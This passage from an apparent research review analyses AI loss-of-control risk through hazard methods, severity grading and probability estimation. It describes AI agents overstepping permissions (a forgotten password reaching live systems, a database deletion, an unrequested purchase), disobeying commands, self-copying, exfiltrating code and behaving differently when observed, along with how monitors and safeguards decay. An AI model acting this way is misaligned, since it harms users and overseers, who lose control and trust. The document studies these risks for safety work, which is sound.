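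Some hazards concern the control algorithm, the controller's way of choosing what to do. The rules may be missing because regulation has fallen behind the technology. Staff may know they should switch a system off but be unwilling to because the business relies on it. A company may drop its precautions after a period without accidents, taking this as proof that they were never needed. If the AI system works much faster than its overseers, they may have to act on predictions of what it will do, and these predictions are likely to be poor.

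Others concern the process model, meaning the controller's beliefs. Overseers may underestimate a model and give it safeguards that suit a weaker one, which is how H-4 often arises. They may also overestimate it and rely on it for work it cannot do. They can also be wrong about its goals, because a model may behave the same way in tests whether it has the goal its developers intended or a different one.

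The controlled process, which here contains the AI system, may not respond to a command as intended. A misaligned system may comply only when a command does not interfere with its own goals. A system may also disregard a command because it understands the situation better than its overseers and recognises that obeying would cause harm. The result might be good on that occasion, but the overseers could no longer rely on their commands, and they might be unable to tell such a system from a misaligned one until it was too late.

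Finally, hazards can arise in the channels that carry commands and feedback, which engineers call actuators and sensors. Feedback can arrive late, incomplete or wrong, and a command can fail to reach the system.

In one worked example, an imaginary intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag possible bomb plots. Officers check samples of both flagged and unflagged messages. They might miscalculate the agent's error rate, or come to depend on it so much that they keep using its results after it has made mistakes. Neither failure requires deception, and the scenario is close to passive loss of control.

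Several such weaknesses can build up before an accident happens. According to the study, Leveson advises investigators to find out how the organisation allowed its controls to decay, rather than concentrate on the event that finally set off the accident. Regular audits can catch this decay earlier, as can requiring someone to reassess the safeguards whenever the system changes.

The catalogue covers one simple arrangement, in which people control a process that contains an AI system already in operation. It leaves out groups of agents, AI systems that oversee other systems, and AI systems that change their own training. The composite developer uses AI monitors, so the catalogue only partly covers even this fairly ordinary company.

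An earlier paper, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025), looks more closely at the decision to stop. It studies an agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might send confidential code to outsiders. In one scenario, the staff responsible for the safeguards detect an attempt to do this but delay the shutdown, because the agent is in the middle of important research and they believe closer monitoring will be enough. Managers underestimate what the company could lose, and the security staff lack the authority to overrule the heads of research.

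In this scenario the alert arrives on time and the off switch works. All the delay comes from the decision, so better monitoring would not have saved the code. A company could look for this weakness by asking who may halt a valuable project at short notice and whether anyone has ever done so.

Mylius concentrated on lost intellectual property, while Carlucci and colleagues also studied the loss of control over the company's own systems. The studies are closely connected, so their shared finding about late shutdowns is not independent confirmation. Sean Fillingham worked on both the December 2025 catalogue and the 2026 analysis, and both groups thank Mylius for his advice. The studies also used the same method on similar imaginary companies.

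These studies also do not show that STPA finds more than other methods would. Mylius compared his results with an existing safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. That safety case was only a sketch and was not presented as exhaustive, so he was likely to find something to add. He says that other systematic methods might lead to similar results. A fair test would compare what two teams found when they analysed the same company using different methods.

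### What the published frameworks leave out

An analyst using STPA has to know who controls what, and outsiders must piece this together from what companies publish. Carlucci and colleagues used a second method, Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA), to identify what information those documents leave out.

Engineers normally use STECA early in design. They start from a description of who will control the system and how, called a "concept of operations", and check whether each control loop is complete, whether someone is responsible for every safety task, and whether the controllers coordinate. No leading AI developer publishes such a document, so Carlucci and colleagues wrote one for their composite company, using developers' safety frameworks, risk reports and the law. Where these sources did not mention something the company would need, the researchers recorded a gap instead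 of guessing.

They found about 50 gaps and inconsistencies. The documents described access controls, monitoring and code review in fair detail, and most of the findings on these measures were about quantity. For example, it was unclear whether a 30-minute delay was short enough, or whether the reviewers could keep up with the number of changes.

The documents said much less about who makes the rules. Carlucci and colleagues identified three patterns:

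- **Tasks with no named owner.** Nobody is named as responsible for setting the model's access to sensitive resources, assessing catastrophic risk, pausing or restricting the model, or reporting incidents to the regulator. California's law requires both the risk assessments and the incident reports.
- **Rules with no named author.** The documents describe the tools that enforce limits on the agent, such as its restricted environment and its list of permitted commands. They do not say who decides what those limits are. Reviewers look at one change at a time, so nobody may notice that a long series of small exceptions has made the rules much weaker.
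- **Easier to expand than to restrict.** A named executive can let staff use a new model temporarily before its full audit is complete. No one is named who can withdraw it.

The last finding is less clear-cut than it looks, because in the researchers' own list of control relationships the same executive makes decisions that "authorise or restrict" the scope of deployment. However, the documents do not specify who would withdraw a model already in use, or on what evidence. That omission is still important because this person would have to act quickly.

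A company may have such a person even if its public documents don't mention one, as Carlucci and colleagues point out. But the composite may also understate the gaps in any one company's documents, because it combines the most detailed passages from several companies. An assessor can find out by asking the developer to name a person and a deputy for each task.

### How ordinary work weakens safeguards

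A company could fill all these gaps and still lose control gradually as people go about their normal work. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used Erik Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM). An analyst describes an organisation as a set of activities, or functions, and works out how the results of each affect the others. Every activity varies a little from day to day. The analyst looks for "resonance", in which several variations, each acceptable on their own, combine to produce an unacceptable result.

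Their model of the developer has six functions. An engineer develops software with the agent, the agent writes and runs code, reviewers and automated tests decide whether the code enters the codebase, and the monitoring team looks for suspicious activity. In the background, one function supplies computers and networks, and another sets policies and permissions.

This arrangement has two weak points. The policies affect all four main activities, so a poor policy weakens them all. Because monitoring happens after a session ends, reviewers may also have to accept or reject code before they know whether the monitoring software flagged it as suspicious.

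Carlucci and colleagues describe four ways in which safeguards could wear away.

The first is that controls weaken together. Staff grant exceptions to save time, remove alerts that have never caught anything and keep the same review rules while the amount of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and all reduce the margin of safety. This undermines the usual case for several layers of protection. Three checks that each miss one problem in ten will together miss only one in a thousand if they are independent, but one in ten if they have all been relaxed in the same way and miss the same problems.

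Safeguards can also become outdated suddenly. When the company brings in a new model, the monitoring software and its thresholds still reflect the old model's behaviour, so hazard H-4 exists from the first day.

A slower problem develops as the agent's work accumulates in the codebase. People come to judge its new work against its own earlier code, tests and documentation. If the agent has a consistent bias, that bias may also affect the tests meant to reveal it.

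The fourth problem affects even careful reviewers. The agent supplies an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to focus more on whether the code does what the agent said than on whether the change was a good idea. A company might reduce this effect by having reviewers examine the code before the explanation, although nobody in this study tested that.

FRAM suits the analysis of this kind of gradual erosion, but it assumes that people and systems are doing their best in imperfect conditions. That assumption would fail if an AI system were deliberately working against its controls. The four patterns therefore help explain passive loss of control and accidents, but they do not show how well the safeguards would withstand active resistance. FRAM also normally assumes that technology behaves predictably, but the researchers had to drop this assumption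 because the agent's work varies as much as a person's.

Hollnagel's method is meant for work that analysts have observed, but Carlucci and colleagues had only documents, which describe how companies intend the work to be done. They have not confirmed that any of the four patterns occurs at a real developer. They discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it was an ordinary software quality problem. This is some evidence that they did not simply list everything that might go wrong.

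### Ranking the hazards and paying for the work

Carlucci and colleagues deliberately do not rank the hazards, although a manager will want to know which to deal with first. Ranking would require estimates of how often each hazard occurs and how much harm it does, and they think estimates based on public documents would look more precise than they were. They leave the ranking to people inside a company who can see its incident records.

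Carlucci and colleagues suggest measuring how much of the agent's activity the company monitors, how long it takes to intervene after an alert, how many of the agent's changes each reviewer has to handle, and how many exceptions to the rules are in force and for how long. These figures have to be collected repeatedly, because a framework that was accurate in January doesn't show how tired the reviewers are in June. They recommend that companies publish summaries and give the full data to an auditor in confidence, since the details could expose security weaknesses.

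Companies have released a few such figures. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderately serious alerts over five months, and Anthropic said that people review roughly 30 summaries a week. Neither number measures how many problems the monitoring missed. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would catch the behaviour of a misaligned model.

The usual objection to this kind of analysis is its cost. In response, Mylius cites a trial at Google in which two engineers spent five months applying STPA part-time to the reliability of an online service. They found defects, and Google judged that an earlier analysis would probably have let it prevent at least four major incidents. The result is encouraging, but it is the company's own assessment. Reliability engineers can also check their findings against past incidents, which nobody can yet do for a serious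 loss of control.

Mylius proposes that AI companies begin with a similar trial. One or two people would take a single threat, interview the staff who know the system, map the control structure and list its unsafe commands. They would then compare their findings with the hazards the company had already identified and record the hours they spent. Someone who already works in system safety could learn the method within a few weeks.

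## Grading severity and persistence

Grading outcomes helps a manager judge which hazards could do the most harm. In November 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, proposed a grading method in *The Loss of Control Playbook*. Stix and colleagues rate each event on two scales: severity (how many people it harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to interrupt). Other researchers have since adopted or criticised the method.

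Interrupting the harm means stopping the AI system from doing more damage and ending any harmful process it has already started. If a system releases a virus, people might switch the system off within an hour and still face an epidemic for years. Persistence doesn't include the difficulty of repairing the damage. Stix and colleagues compare the harm to falling dominoes, and persistence to the difficulty of stopping the cascade.

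### From 130 works to 12 scenarios

Stix and colleagues based their grades on outcomes that other writers had described. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, looking for detailed accounts of how an AI system could bring about some outcome. Forty of these scenarios fitted at least one official definition of loss of control. The researchers then kept only those specific enough for them to estimate the damage, using either an existing estimate for a similar disaster or a rough calculation.

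Twelve scenarios remained. Four end in human extinction, two in failures of critical infrastructure and two in engineered pandemics. The other four concern a war, a cybercrime, an economic collapse and the manipulation of people through their email.

The sample is small, and two works supplied half of it, with three scenarios each. Stix and colleagues concede that extinction is unusually easy to price, so their last filter may have kept a disproportionate share of extinction scenarios.

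The paper uses cost as a proxy for both severity and persistence. Studies of power cuts, pandemics, wars and hurricanes suggest that disasters that hurt more people generally cost more. Harm that takes longer to stop also tends to cost more, according to the research it cites on blackouts, heatwaves and recessions.

### Turning dollars into a grade

The formula for both scales is:

*score = 100 × log(loss in dollars) ÷ log(550 trillion)*

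A loss of $1 scores 0 and a loss of $550 trillion scores 100. The scale is logarithmic, so each tenfold increase in the loss adds about 7 points, and a score of 50 corresponds to about $23 million.

Stix and colleagues based their boundary between minor and serious events on the Strategic National Risk Assessment, which the US Department of Homeland Security led in 2011. The assessment set economic thresholds for events of national importance, such as $100 million for earthquakes, floods and cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, and $1 billion for cyberattacks on data. Stix and colleagues chose the $1 billion threshold and adjusted it for inflation to about $1.4 billion. The table compares this figure with three of the scenarios.

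| Event | How Stix and colleagues priced it | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| National risk threshold | The 2011 figure for attacks on data, adjusted for inflation | $1.4 billion | 62 |
| An AI system copies itself to other computers and robs financial institutions | The scenario mentions "billions of dollars", so they assumed $3 billion | $3 billion | 64 |
| AI systems that run power grids cause longer and longer blackouts and shut people out | 5 to 15 per cent of US and EU electricity demand goes unmet for three months | $2.26 trillion | 84 |
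| Human extinction | The average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate that values each life at $50,000 | $543.5 trillion | 100 |

The two boundaries produce three grades. **Deviation** covers events below the national threshold, which cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. **Bounded loss of control** covers great damage or suffering that people can contain, though with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall in this grade. **Strict loss of control** covers harm that is permanent and as severe as possible. The other four scenarios, which all involve extinction, fall in this grade. The lower boundary of strict loss of control is only illustrative, because Stix and colleagues found no figure for an existential catastrophe in the literature.

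Stix and colleagues include Deviation on their scale but don't count it as loss of control. They put the Replit database deletion in this category, along with an incident in which OpenAI's agent Operator bought something when its user had only asked it to find the cheapest option. None of their 12 scenarios fell below the threshold for loss of control, and they infer that researchers don't use the term for such small events. They also argue against reading the European code broadly enough to cover these events, since it treats loss of control as a systemic risk with a significant impact on the EU market.

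The inference from the scenarios is weak because Stix and colleagues chose works whose writers were discussing the implications of future AI progress and had little reason to describe minor incidents such as an unwanted purchase. A minimum level of harm may still help a government decide when to mobilise, but the literature does not establish what that level should be.

### Grading the coding agent

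The four endings of the pharmacy software case show how much information a grade requires.

| Ending | Likely grade | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped in 40 minutes | Deviation | Whether any hospital acted on faulty data before the repair |
| Contained after a week | Deviation by cost, Bounded by difficulty | The hospitals' losses, and how much of the company's cost went on stopping the agent |
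| Never stopped | Deviation by cost, but nobody can contain it | How many copies exist, what they are doing and what else they could reach |
| Unsupervised for a year | None until someone checks the changes | What hundreds of unapproved changes have done |

The week-long outage cost the company $60 million, which scores 53. The $60 million excludes the hospitals' losses. If 2,000 hospitals used the software, they would have to lose an average of $670,000 each for the total to reach $1.4 billion. To find out whether they lost that much, an assessor would need records of overtime, spoiled medicines and postponed treatment, which the company doesn't have.

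Even with those records, the grade would be uncertain. Stix and colleagues describe deviations as simple to stop at little or no cost. Stopping this agent took a week, which by that description suggests Bounded, although the dollar threshold suggests Deviation.

The agent that nobody ever stops is even harder to grade. Suppose its copies use $2 million of stolen computing time a year. The total would take 700 years to reach the national threshold, so the event would remain a Deviation by cost even though nobody can interrupt it. A grade based on the harm done so far also does not account for what the copies might do next.

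After an AI system has run unsupervised for a year, there may be no visible harm to assess. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control can be a "creeping problem", in which it is hard to say when people lost control and the damage has yet to appear. An accurate risk register would list such a case as "not yet graded" and give a date by which someone must examine the logs.

### One number for two scales

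These difficulties arise largely because Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence. They considered the two roughly equivalent in the scenarios, which rarely described persistence in enough detail for a separate estimate. Every scenario therefore has the same score on both scales, so their graph cannot show whether severe events are harder to stop. They leave cases where severity and persistence differ to future research.

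In one scenario, an AI email assistant gradually makes people more anxious and distrustful. Stix and colleagues estimate the harm at $6.32 billion, the yearly medical cost if one more American adult in every hundred had an anxiety disorder. The resulting score of 66 ranks the assistant as more persistent than the self-copying bank robber, which scores 64. But people could stop using the assistant, whereas the robber empties the accounts of anyone who tries to stop it.

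Uuk and colleagues summarise Bounded loss of control as high in severity and low in persistence. This is hard to reconcile with Apollo's description of such events as difficult to contain, but that combination would be a natural category if the scheme measured severity and persistence separately.

Monetary estimates also measure some harms badly. The $5.5 trillion estimate for a war between the United States and China covers disrupted trade but not deaths or destroyed cities. For one of the pandemics, Stix and colleagues assume that 25 to 35 per cent of humanity dies and value each life at $50,000, for a total of about $120 trillion. If they had valued each life at $500,000, even the lower death toll would have cost $1,000 trillion, which is above the top of the scale, although three-quarters of humanity would survive.

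The lower boundary depends just as much on the choice of threshold. If an AI system did $500 million of damage to power stations, the damage would be well above the American threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure but would still count as a Deviation under the Apollo scheme. The boundary also suits a very large economy. A loss of $1.4 billion would be a tiny share of US output, but 14 per cent of output in a country that produces $10 billion a year.

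Stix and colleagues say that none of their boundaries is exact and that cost may not be the best proxy. They suggest that other researchers try measures of health or wellbeing. Until someone does, an assessor can use the three grades as descriptions but should separately record severity, as the number of people harmed, and persistence, as the hours or days until the harm stops.

### A permanent loss that kills nobody

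In the summary of the Apollo study, the top grade, Strict loss of control, applies only to human extinction. But people could also survive and permanently lose control of their future. Stix and colleagues exclude such disempowerment because its uncertainty does not suit their method, and they ask future researchers how to quantify it. They reviewed 130 works, including one by Kulveit and colleagues on gradual disempowerment, but drew none of their 12 scenarios from it.

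Disempowerment still entered the graph indirectly. Two of the four extinction scenarios come from arguments by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Joseph Carlsmith about permanent disempowerment. Dung considers extinction the most likely form of disempowerment, while Carlsmith calls it "one salient route" there. Stix and colleagues treated both scenarios as extinction, so the top grade includes these arguments only where disempowerment involves extinction.

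They describe the upper boundary more widely, as the point at which humanity loses control over its future "in an absolute sense". This would seem to include an event that people survive but that leaves them unable ever again to decide anything important. Such an event is too permanent to count as Bounded, but it isn't Strict either because people survive it.

A better price estimate would not solve this, because relative disempowerment can come with prosperity, and there might be no economic loss to enter in the formula. An assessor who takes this outcome seriously could define the top grade by permanence and scale alone, and record the number of deaths separately. The top grade could then include permanent losses other than extinction, and the death count would still distinguish extinction from them.

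### How researchers used the grades in 2026

*Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie et al., 2026), a study of how outsiders might detect uncontrolled AI systems from public information, adopts the three grades to measure severity. It adds time as another dimension, because people can lose influence gradually without any single event to grade. Persistence does not capture the speed of a loss, since sudden and gradual losses can be equally hard to interrupt.

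Bollinger and colleagues see a similar logic in the warning levels of Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. But those levels summarise the signs seen so far, while a grade describes the harm an event does.

They also cite the 13-hour outage that Amazon's coding agent caused in December 2025 as the kind of failure that current testing misses. The outage would probably be a Deviation. To confirm this, an assessor would need to know what losses Amazon's customers suffered, and how many of the 13 hours staff spent stopping the agent and how many on repairs.

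*The Missing Boundary* (2026) sets no minimum level of harm. Under its definition, loss of control occurs when an agent takes an action its operator has not authorised, the action has an observable effect outside the agent, and no safeguard prevents that effect. Renaming a single file without authorisation therefore counts, unless a safeguard blocks it. This definition suits experimenters, who need a clear yes or no for every trial. A government using it would also need severity grades to distinguish a renamed file from a blackout.

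Uuk and colleagues criticize the Apollo study more broadly, placing it among analyses that rely on high-level arguments, speculative scenarios or external factors and do little to assess whether AI systems have the dangerous properties in question. The description is fair, but Stix and colleagues state that they do not estimate how likely any scenario is, so a grade of Strict is not evidence that the event will happen.

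### From a grade to a decision

Apollo Research's summary of *The Loss of Control Playbook* recommends different legal duties, standards and responses for each grade, but does not specify them. A practical way to fill the gap is to grade the worst plausible malfunction before deploying a system, then see whether restrictions would lower the grade. Stix and colleagues describe restricting a system's deployment context, affordances and permissions.

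A system's deployment context is what it is used for and where. A military system that transcribes old documents carries much less risk than one that selects targets. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could have severe effects and complexity or lack of time could let it spread to other systems. Their examples are critical infrastructure, the military and AI research. They would reject some uses outright, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

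Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) examines the last of these contexts. It traces how a misaligned system that helps build AI models might pass its misalignment on to its successors. An assessor would need more detail on outcomes and mitigations to grade each pathway, which Apollo Research plans to develop.

Affordances are the resources and opportunities available to a system, such as the internet or a cloud account, and permissions are what it is allowed to do with them. For example, a system might have access to a social media site, which is an affordance, but have permission only to read posts.

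Stix and colleagues chose these levers because researchers do not agree on which capabilities could cause a loss of control, at what level they become dangerous or how they combine. A company can withdraw an agent's access to a database without settling these questions. The approach has some experimental support. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a study in which agents stopped overstepping their limits once researchers restored a weakened constraint.

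### An email assistant, step by step

Stix and colleagues illustrate the levers, starting with context, using the example of an AI assistant that summarises and answers one person's email. If the inbox mostly receives newsletters and invitations, a malfunction might cancel a subscription or arrange an unwanted meeting, so the worst plausible result is a Deviation. The context is high-stakes if a leaked message could endanger someone's life.

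Next they list what the assistant can reach: the email system, the user's calendar, the internet and the user's files. They remove internet access because the user can supply any information the assistant lacks when answering messages. They also look at its permissions to read, send and delete messages and to download attachments. Deleting is unnecessary, since archiving tidies the inbox just as well and lets the user recover a message.

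They then narrow what remains:

- **Files.** The assistant could attach a confidential document to an email. The user can limit it to one folder, approve each message before it goes out or attach files by hand.
- **Old messages.** It could reveal the contents of one conversation in another, so it sees only the current thread.
- **Calendar.** It sees which hours are free but not the details of appointments.
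- **Attachments.** It downloads none, or only small files of safer types, to reduce the risk of malware.

Archiving instead of deleting lowers severity, because a mistake destroys nothing. Requiring approval before sending also lowers persistence, because the user can stop a leak before the assistant repeats it.

The example leaves out attackers who hide instructions in an email to take over the assistant. This is a large omission because the assistant reads messages from strangers, and a real assessment would have to cover such attacks. The restrictions make the assistant less useful, and Stix and colleagues expect commercial pressure to loosen such limits over time. This is part of their case that a serious threat will eventually arise. They recommend repeating the exercise whenever the risk changes, for instance when a more capable model replaces the old one.

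The pharmacy company's coding agent would have been harder to assess. Its task was routine, but the context was high-stakes because hospitals depended on the software. The company thought it had confined the agent to the test copy, where it could hardly have caused more than a Deviation. The agent had no permission to change the live system, but the forgotten password gave it the affordance to do so, and it could plausibly have caused shortages costly enough to count as Bounded. A list of the access staff meant to provide would have omitted the password, so the company needed to search the agent's working environment for passwords before relying on the lower grade.

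## Estimating likelihood

A severity grade describes how bad an event would be. Deciding how much to spend on preventing the event also requires an estimate of how likely it is, but there is no record of past loss-of-control events on which to base one. Nuclear engineers once had a similar problem. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published the Reactor Safety Study. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study as the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. The engineers split the failure into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined the results. This approach, called probabilistic risk assessment, grew out of the nuclear and aerospace industries, and chemical manufacturers also adopted it.

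### From steps to a probability

The pharmacy software company could use the same approach for its coding agent. Suppose it wants to know how likely the agent is, during a single task, to break into the live system and stay there despite the staff's efforts to stop it. The probabilities below are invented.

| Step | What has to happen | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Opportunity | The agent comes across a working password for the live system | 1 in 100 |
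| Attempt | Having found the password, the agent uses it without permission | 1 in 50 |
| Success | Having tried, the agent gets past the remaining access checks | 1 in 2 |
| Failure to contain | With the agent inside, staff cannot stop it | 1 in 100 |

Multiplying the four estimates gives a one in a million chance per task. If the agent does 20,000 tasks a year, the annual chance of at least one such event is about 2 per cent.

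The multiplication is valid only if each probability takes the earlier steps as given:

*P(all four) = P(opportunity) × P(attempt, given opportunity) × P(success, given both) × P(failure to contain, given all three)*

The last figure should be the chance that staff fail to stop an agent that has already got past the access checks. Suppose the company instead took it from drills in which staff stopped 99 out of 100 agents that had made ordinary mistakes. The drills may understate the risk, because the weakness that let an agent past the checks, perhaps a log that nobody reads, may also hide it from the security team. If staff would fail to stop one in ten agents that get past the checks, the probability per task rises to one in 100,000 and the yearly chance to 18 per cent, with the first three figures unchanged. Dependence between the steps can also lower the risk. For example, an agent that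 tries several locked accounts before finding the right one may set off alarms that make it easier to stop.

Errors also multiply. If each of the four figures could be three times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Analysts therefore often give each step a range and use a computer to draw thousands of combinations, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation, to see how often the extremes coincide. The result still covers only one route to the outcome, since the agent might also get in through a software flaw or persuade an employee to help it.

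A chain can be useful even when nobody trusts its overall estimate. If the company removes nine out of ten forgotten passwords, it cuts the risk on this route by about nine tenths, whatever the true probabilities of the other steps, as long as they stay the same. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) recommends looking for such bottlenecks, especially a single capability that opens up a set of pathways.

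### Three missing ingredients

Carlucci and colleagues rejected this method because they thought every stage of it fails for loss of control. They pointed out that there is no agreed way to split the pathway into steps, and that no catastrophic loss of control has ever happened, so there is no rate to check a total against. They also considered tests of propensity too immature to supply reliable numbers, which leaves the "attempt" row of the table almost empty.

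Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling, although developers are supposed to use "state of the art" methods under the European code. They point out that traditional probabilistic risk assessment relies on analysts identifying in advance how a system can fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* mentions researchers who argue that classic probabilistic frameworks cannot apply to loss of control at all, though some of these researchers want to adapt them.

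### Writing down a pathway

Assessors can propose a pathway even though none is agreed, but the lack of agreement makes their assessments hard to compare. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) offer a procedure for proposing one in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. They accept much of the criticism, and compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running. An AI model has no parts comparable to a power grid's generators and transformers, which have known failure rates.

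In one method, assessors examine a system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, the resources it can reach and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they build scenarios by working forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. They then estimate the probability of each step given the earlier ones. An assessor can justify a low estimate by showing that the system lacks an ability the scenario requires.

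Wisakanto and colleagues express the result as a band because they think an exact figure for an unprecedented event would be falsely precise. The bands run from LL-8 (odds between 1:1 and 1:10) down to LL-0 (odds longer than one in a trillion). The pharmacy company's 18 per cent would fall in the top band and its 2 per cent in a lower one, so the mistake about containment would change the result even on this coarse scale.

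When team members disagree, they compare their reasoning and keep the highest estimate that is still defensible after discussion. The summary also shows only the worst scenario in each group. These rules prevent averaging from hiding a serious danger, but they can hide the combined effect of many smaller ones. If thirty independent scenarios each have a 1 per cent chance of happening, the chance that at least one will happen is 26 per cent, but the summary would show a likelihood of 1 per cent.

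The procedure favours breadth over depth, which Wisakanto and colleagues defend as preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question". Its spreadsheet was still in early user testing when they published the procedure. Expert reviewers liked how the procedure breaks down scenarios, but their approval is not evidence that two teams assessing the same model would choose the same bands.

### Borrowing from cybercrime

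Estimates of the likelihood of cybercrime can draw on records that loss of control lacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a project of the research organisation SaferAI, presents nine models of attacks by people who use AI, from simple phishing to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage a success causes. To find the probability of success, the researchers divided an attack into steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' tactics, and estimated the chance that each step would succeed if the previous one had.

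The researchers first estimated the risk without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. They then estimated how the figures would change if attackers had an AI system that could solve security problems of a given difficulty. For one risk model, of ransomware attacks on small firms, they approached 43 human experts, nine of whom gave estimates, discussed them and revised them. Ten factors at five levels of AI ability require 50 estimates from each expert, so for the other eight risk models the researchers used a language model to simulate five different experts.

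On the ransomware model, where Murray and colleagues could compare simulated experts with human ones, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human ones on average. But their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70 per cent lower, and the increase in total risk was sometimes more than ten times as large when calculated from the human estimates. In two of the nine models, current AI reduced the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to hinder attackers and gave narrower ranges than the original data. They call the results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

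These results are weak by the standards of a field with good records, but publishing them is useful because critics can point to the specific figure that seems wrong. This is much harder when a report calls a risk "significant".

The method has a deeper problem with loss of control because it measures change from a baseline. Murray and colleagues note that for attacks that don't yet happen, the baseline numbers of attackers and attempts are zero. Multiplying zero doesn't give a useful answer, so someone has to choose an absolute figure without a starting point. They add that entirely new AI threats would need a different approach. Jakub Kryś of SaferAI worked on both these models and the study by Carlucci and colleagues, so the objection doesn't come only from people who distrust such models in general.

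It is strongest for catastrophes. Lesser events have happened, including the Replit deletion, and companies keep logs of agents that exceed their permissions. A developer could use its own records to estimate the opportunity, attempt and success rows for ordinary agents. The row for failed containment, which affects the total most, would remain mostly guesswork.

### Can tests measure propensity?

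Newer work answers part of the objection about propensity tests. In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 13 AI models 29 sets of tasks covering motives that conflict with people's intentions, capabilities that could do harm, and the ability to evade monitoring. They multiplied the scores for these three factors, reasoning that the danger is high only when all three are present.

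To test whether the score predicted failures, they ran the models through 400 simulated cases in which an agent could pursue a harmful aim. A case counted as a failure only if the agent achieved the aim and a monitoring model, GPT-4.1, missed it. Models with higher scores failed more often. The correlation between overall score and average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect correlation, but it fell to 0.57 for individual scenarios. Capability alone did not explain the differences. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro showed similar capability, but Gemini failed more often.

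With only 13 models, the usual margin of error around 0.84 runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. Huang and colleagues also built every scenario from the behaviours that made up the score, so a match was more likely than it would be with real incidents. The score may help a developer rank its models or choose what to fix, but it isn't a probability. A model with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to attempt anything in a hospital's software.

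### What zero events can prove

A company may prefer to rely on experience. Suppose it has observed 10,000 deployments of an agent without a loss of control. If the true chance per deployment is *p*, the probability of such a record is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which is about 5 per cent when *p* is 0.03 per cent. Any higher rate would have produced at least one loss of control more than 95 per cent of the time, so statisticians call 0.03 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound. Dividing three by the number of trials quickly approximates this bound.

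A bound of 0.03 per cent still allows for 300 events in a million deployments. To lower the bound to one in a million, the company would need about three million deployments without an event. Aviation rules can require a catastrophic failure to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by observation alone would take about three billion hours without such a failure. Engineers can instead analyse an aircraft's parts, but they can analyse much less of an AI model in this way.

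The 0.03 per cent figure also assumes that the deployments are independent and that someone would have noticed every event. The bound changes greatly when these assumptions fail.

| What lies behind the clean record | Upper bound | Possible events per million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent deployments, every event noticed | 0.03% | 300 |
| The same, but monitoring notices only half of events | 0.06% | 600 |
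| 100 different tasks, each repeated 100 times with identical results | 3% | 30,000 |
| The agent behaves differently when observed | None for unobserved use | Unknown |

The last row is the most serious for loss of control. If an agent behaves well whenever it detects monitoring, its record will be clean whether its rate of misconduct elsewhere is one in a million or one in ten, and more observation of the same kind doesn't help. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues report that researchers have already documented strategic changes of behaviour under evaluation. A company can reduce the problem by sampling real work in ways the agent cannot detect, but the bound then applies only to the kind of work sampled and the model that did it, so each new model needs a new sample.

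Counting less serious events gives more information. If the agent tried to use a forbidden password in ten of the 10,000 deployments, the company could estimate the rate of attempts at 0.1 per cent, with a range of about 0.05 to 0.18 per cent. It would still have to find out how often an attempt leads to anything worse.

### Five per cent as a threshold

Some analysts argue that governments can act without first settling the probability. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues at IST, for example, claim that a five per cent chance of the worst case would be enough to justify making loss of control a security priority, though they do not forecast that the chance is five per cent.

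The right threshold depends on the size of the loss, the cost of acting and how much the action would help. For example, Stix and colleagues priced a scenario of AI-run power grids at $2.26 trillion. A 5 per cent chance of that loss has an expected cost of $113 billion, so a programme that cut the chance by a tenth would be worth up to $11.3 billion. If the programme cost $100 million, it would break even at a probability of about 0.04 per cent. If it cost $50 billion, the probability would have to be 22 per cent. A 5 per cent threshold is therefore far too high for cheap precautions and may be too low for very expensive ones.

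The claim also lacks a time period. A risk of 5 per cent a year comes to about 40 per cent over a decade, while 5 per cent over a century is about one in 2,000 a year. "Worst case" has no fixed meaning either. The top warning level in the IST framework describes large-scale harm with few options for containing it, whereas the top grade in Apollo's scheme is human extinction.

Most of the national security professionals in IST's later survey gave probabilities above five per cent, but this does not supply the missing premise, because they were estimating the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years. That outcome could be much less severe than any worst case. A government also cannot use the claim to rank loss of control against a pandemic or a war, since the probability of either may also exceed five per cent.

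### Apollo's state of vulnerability

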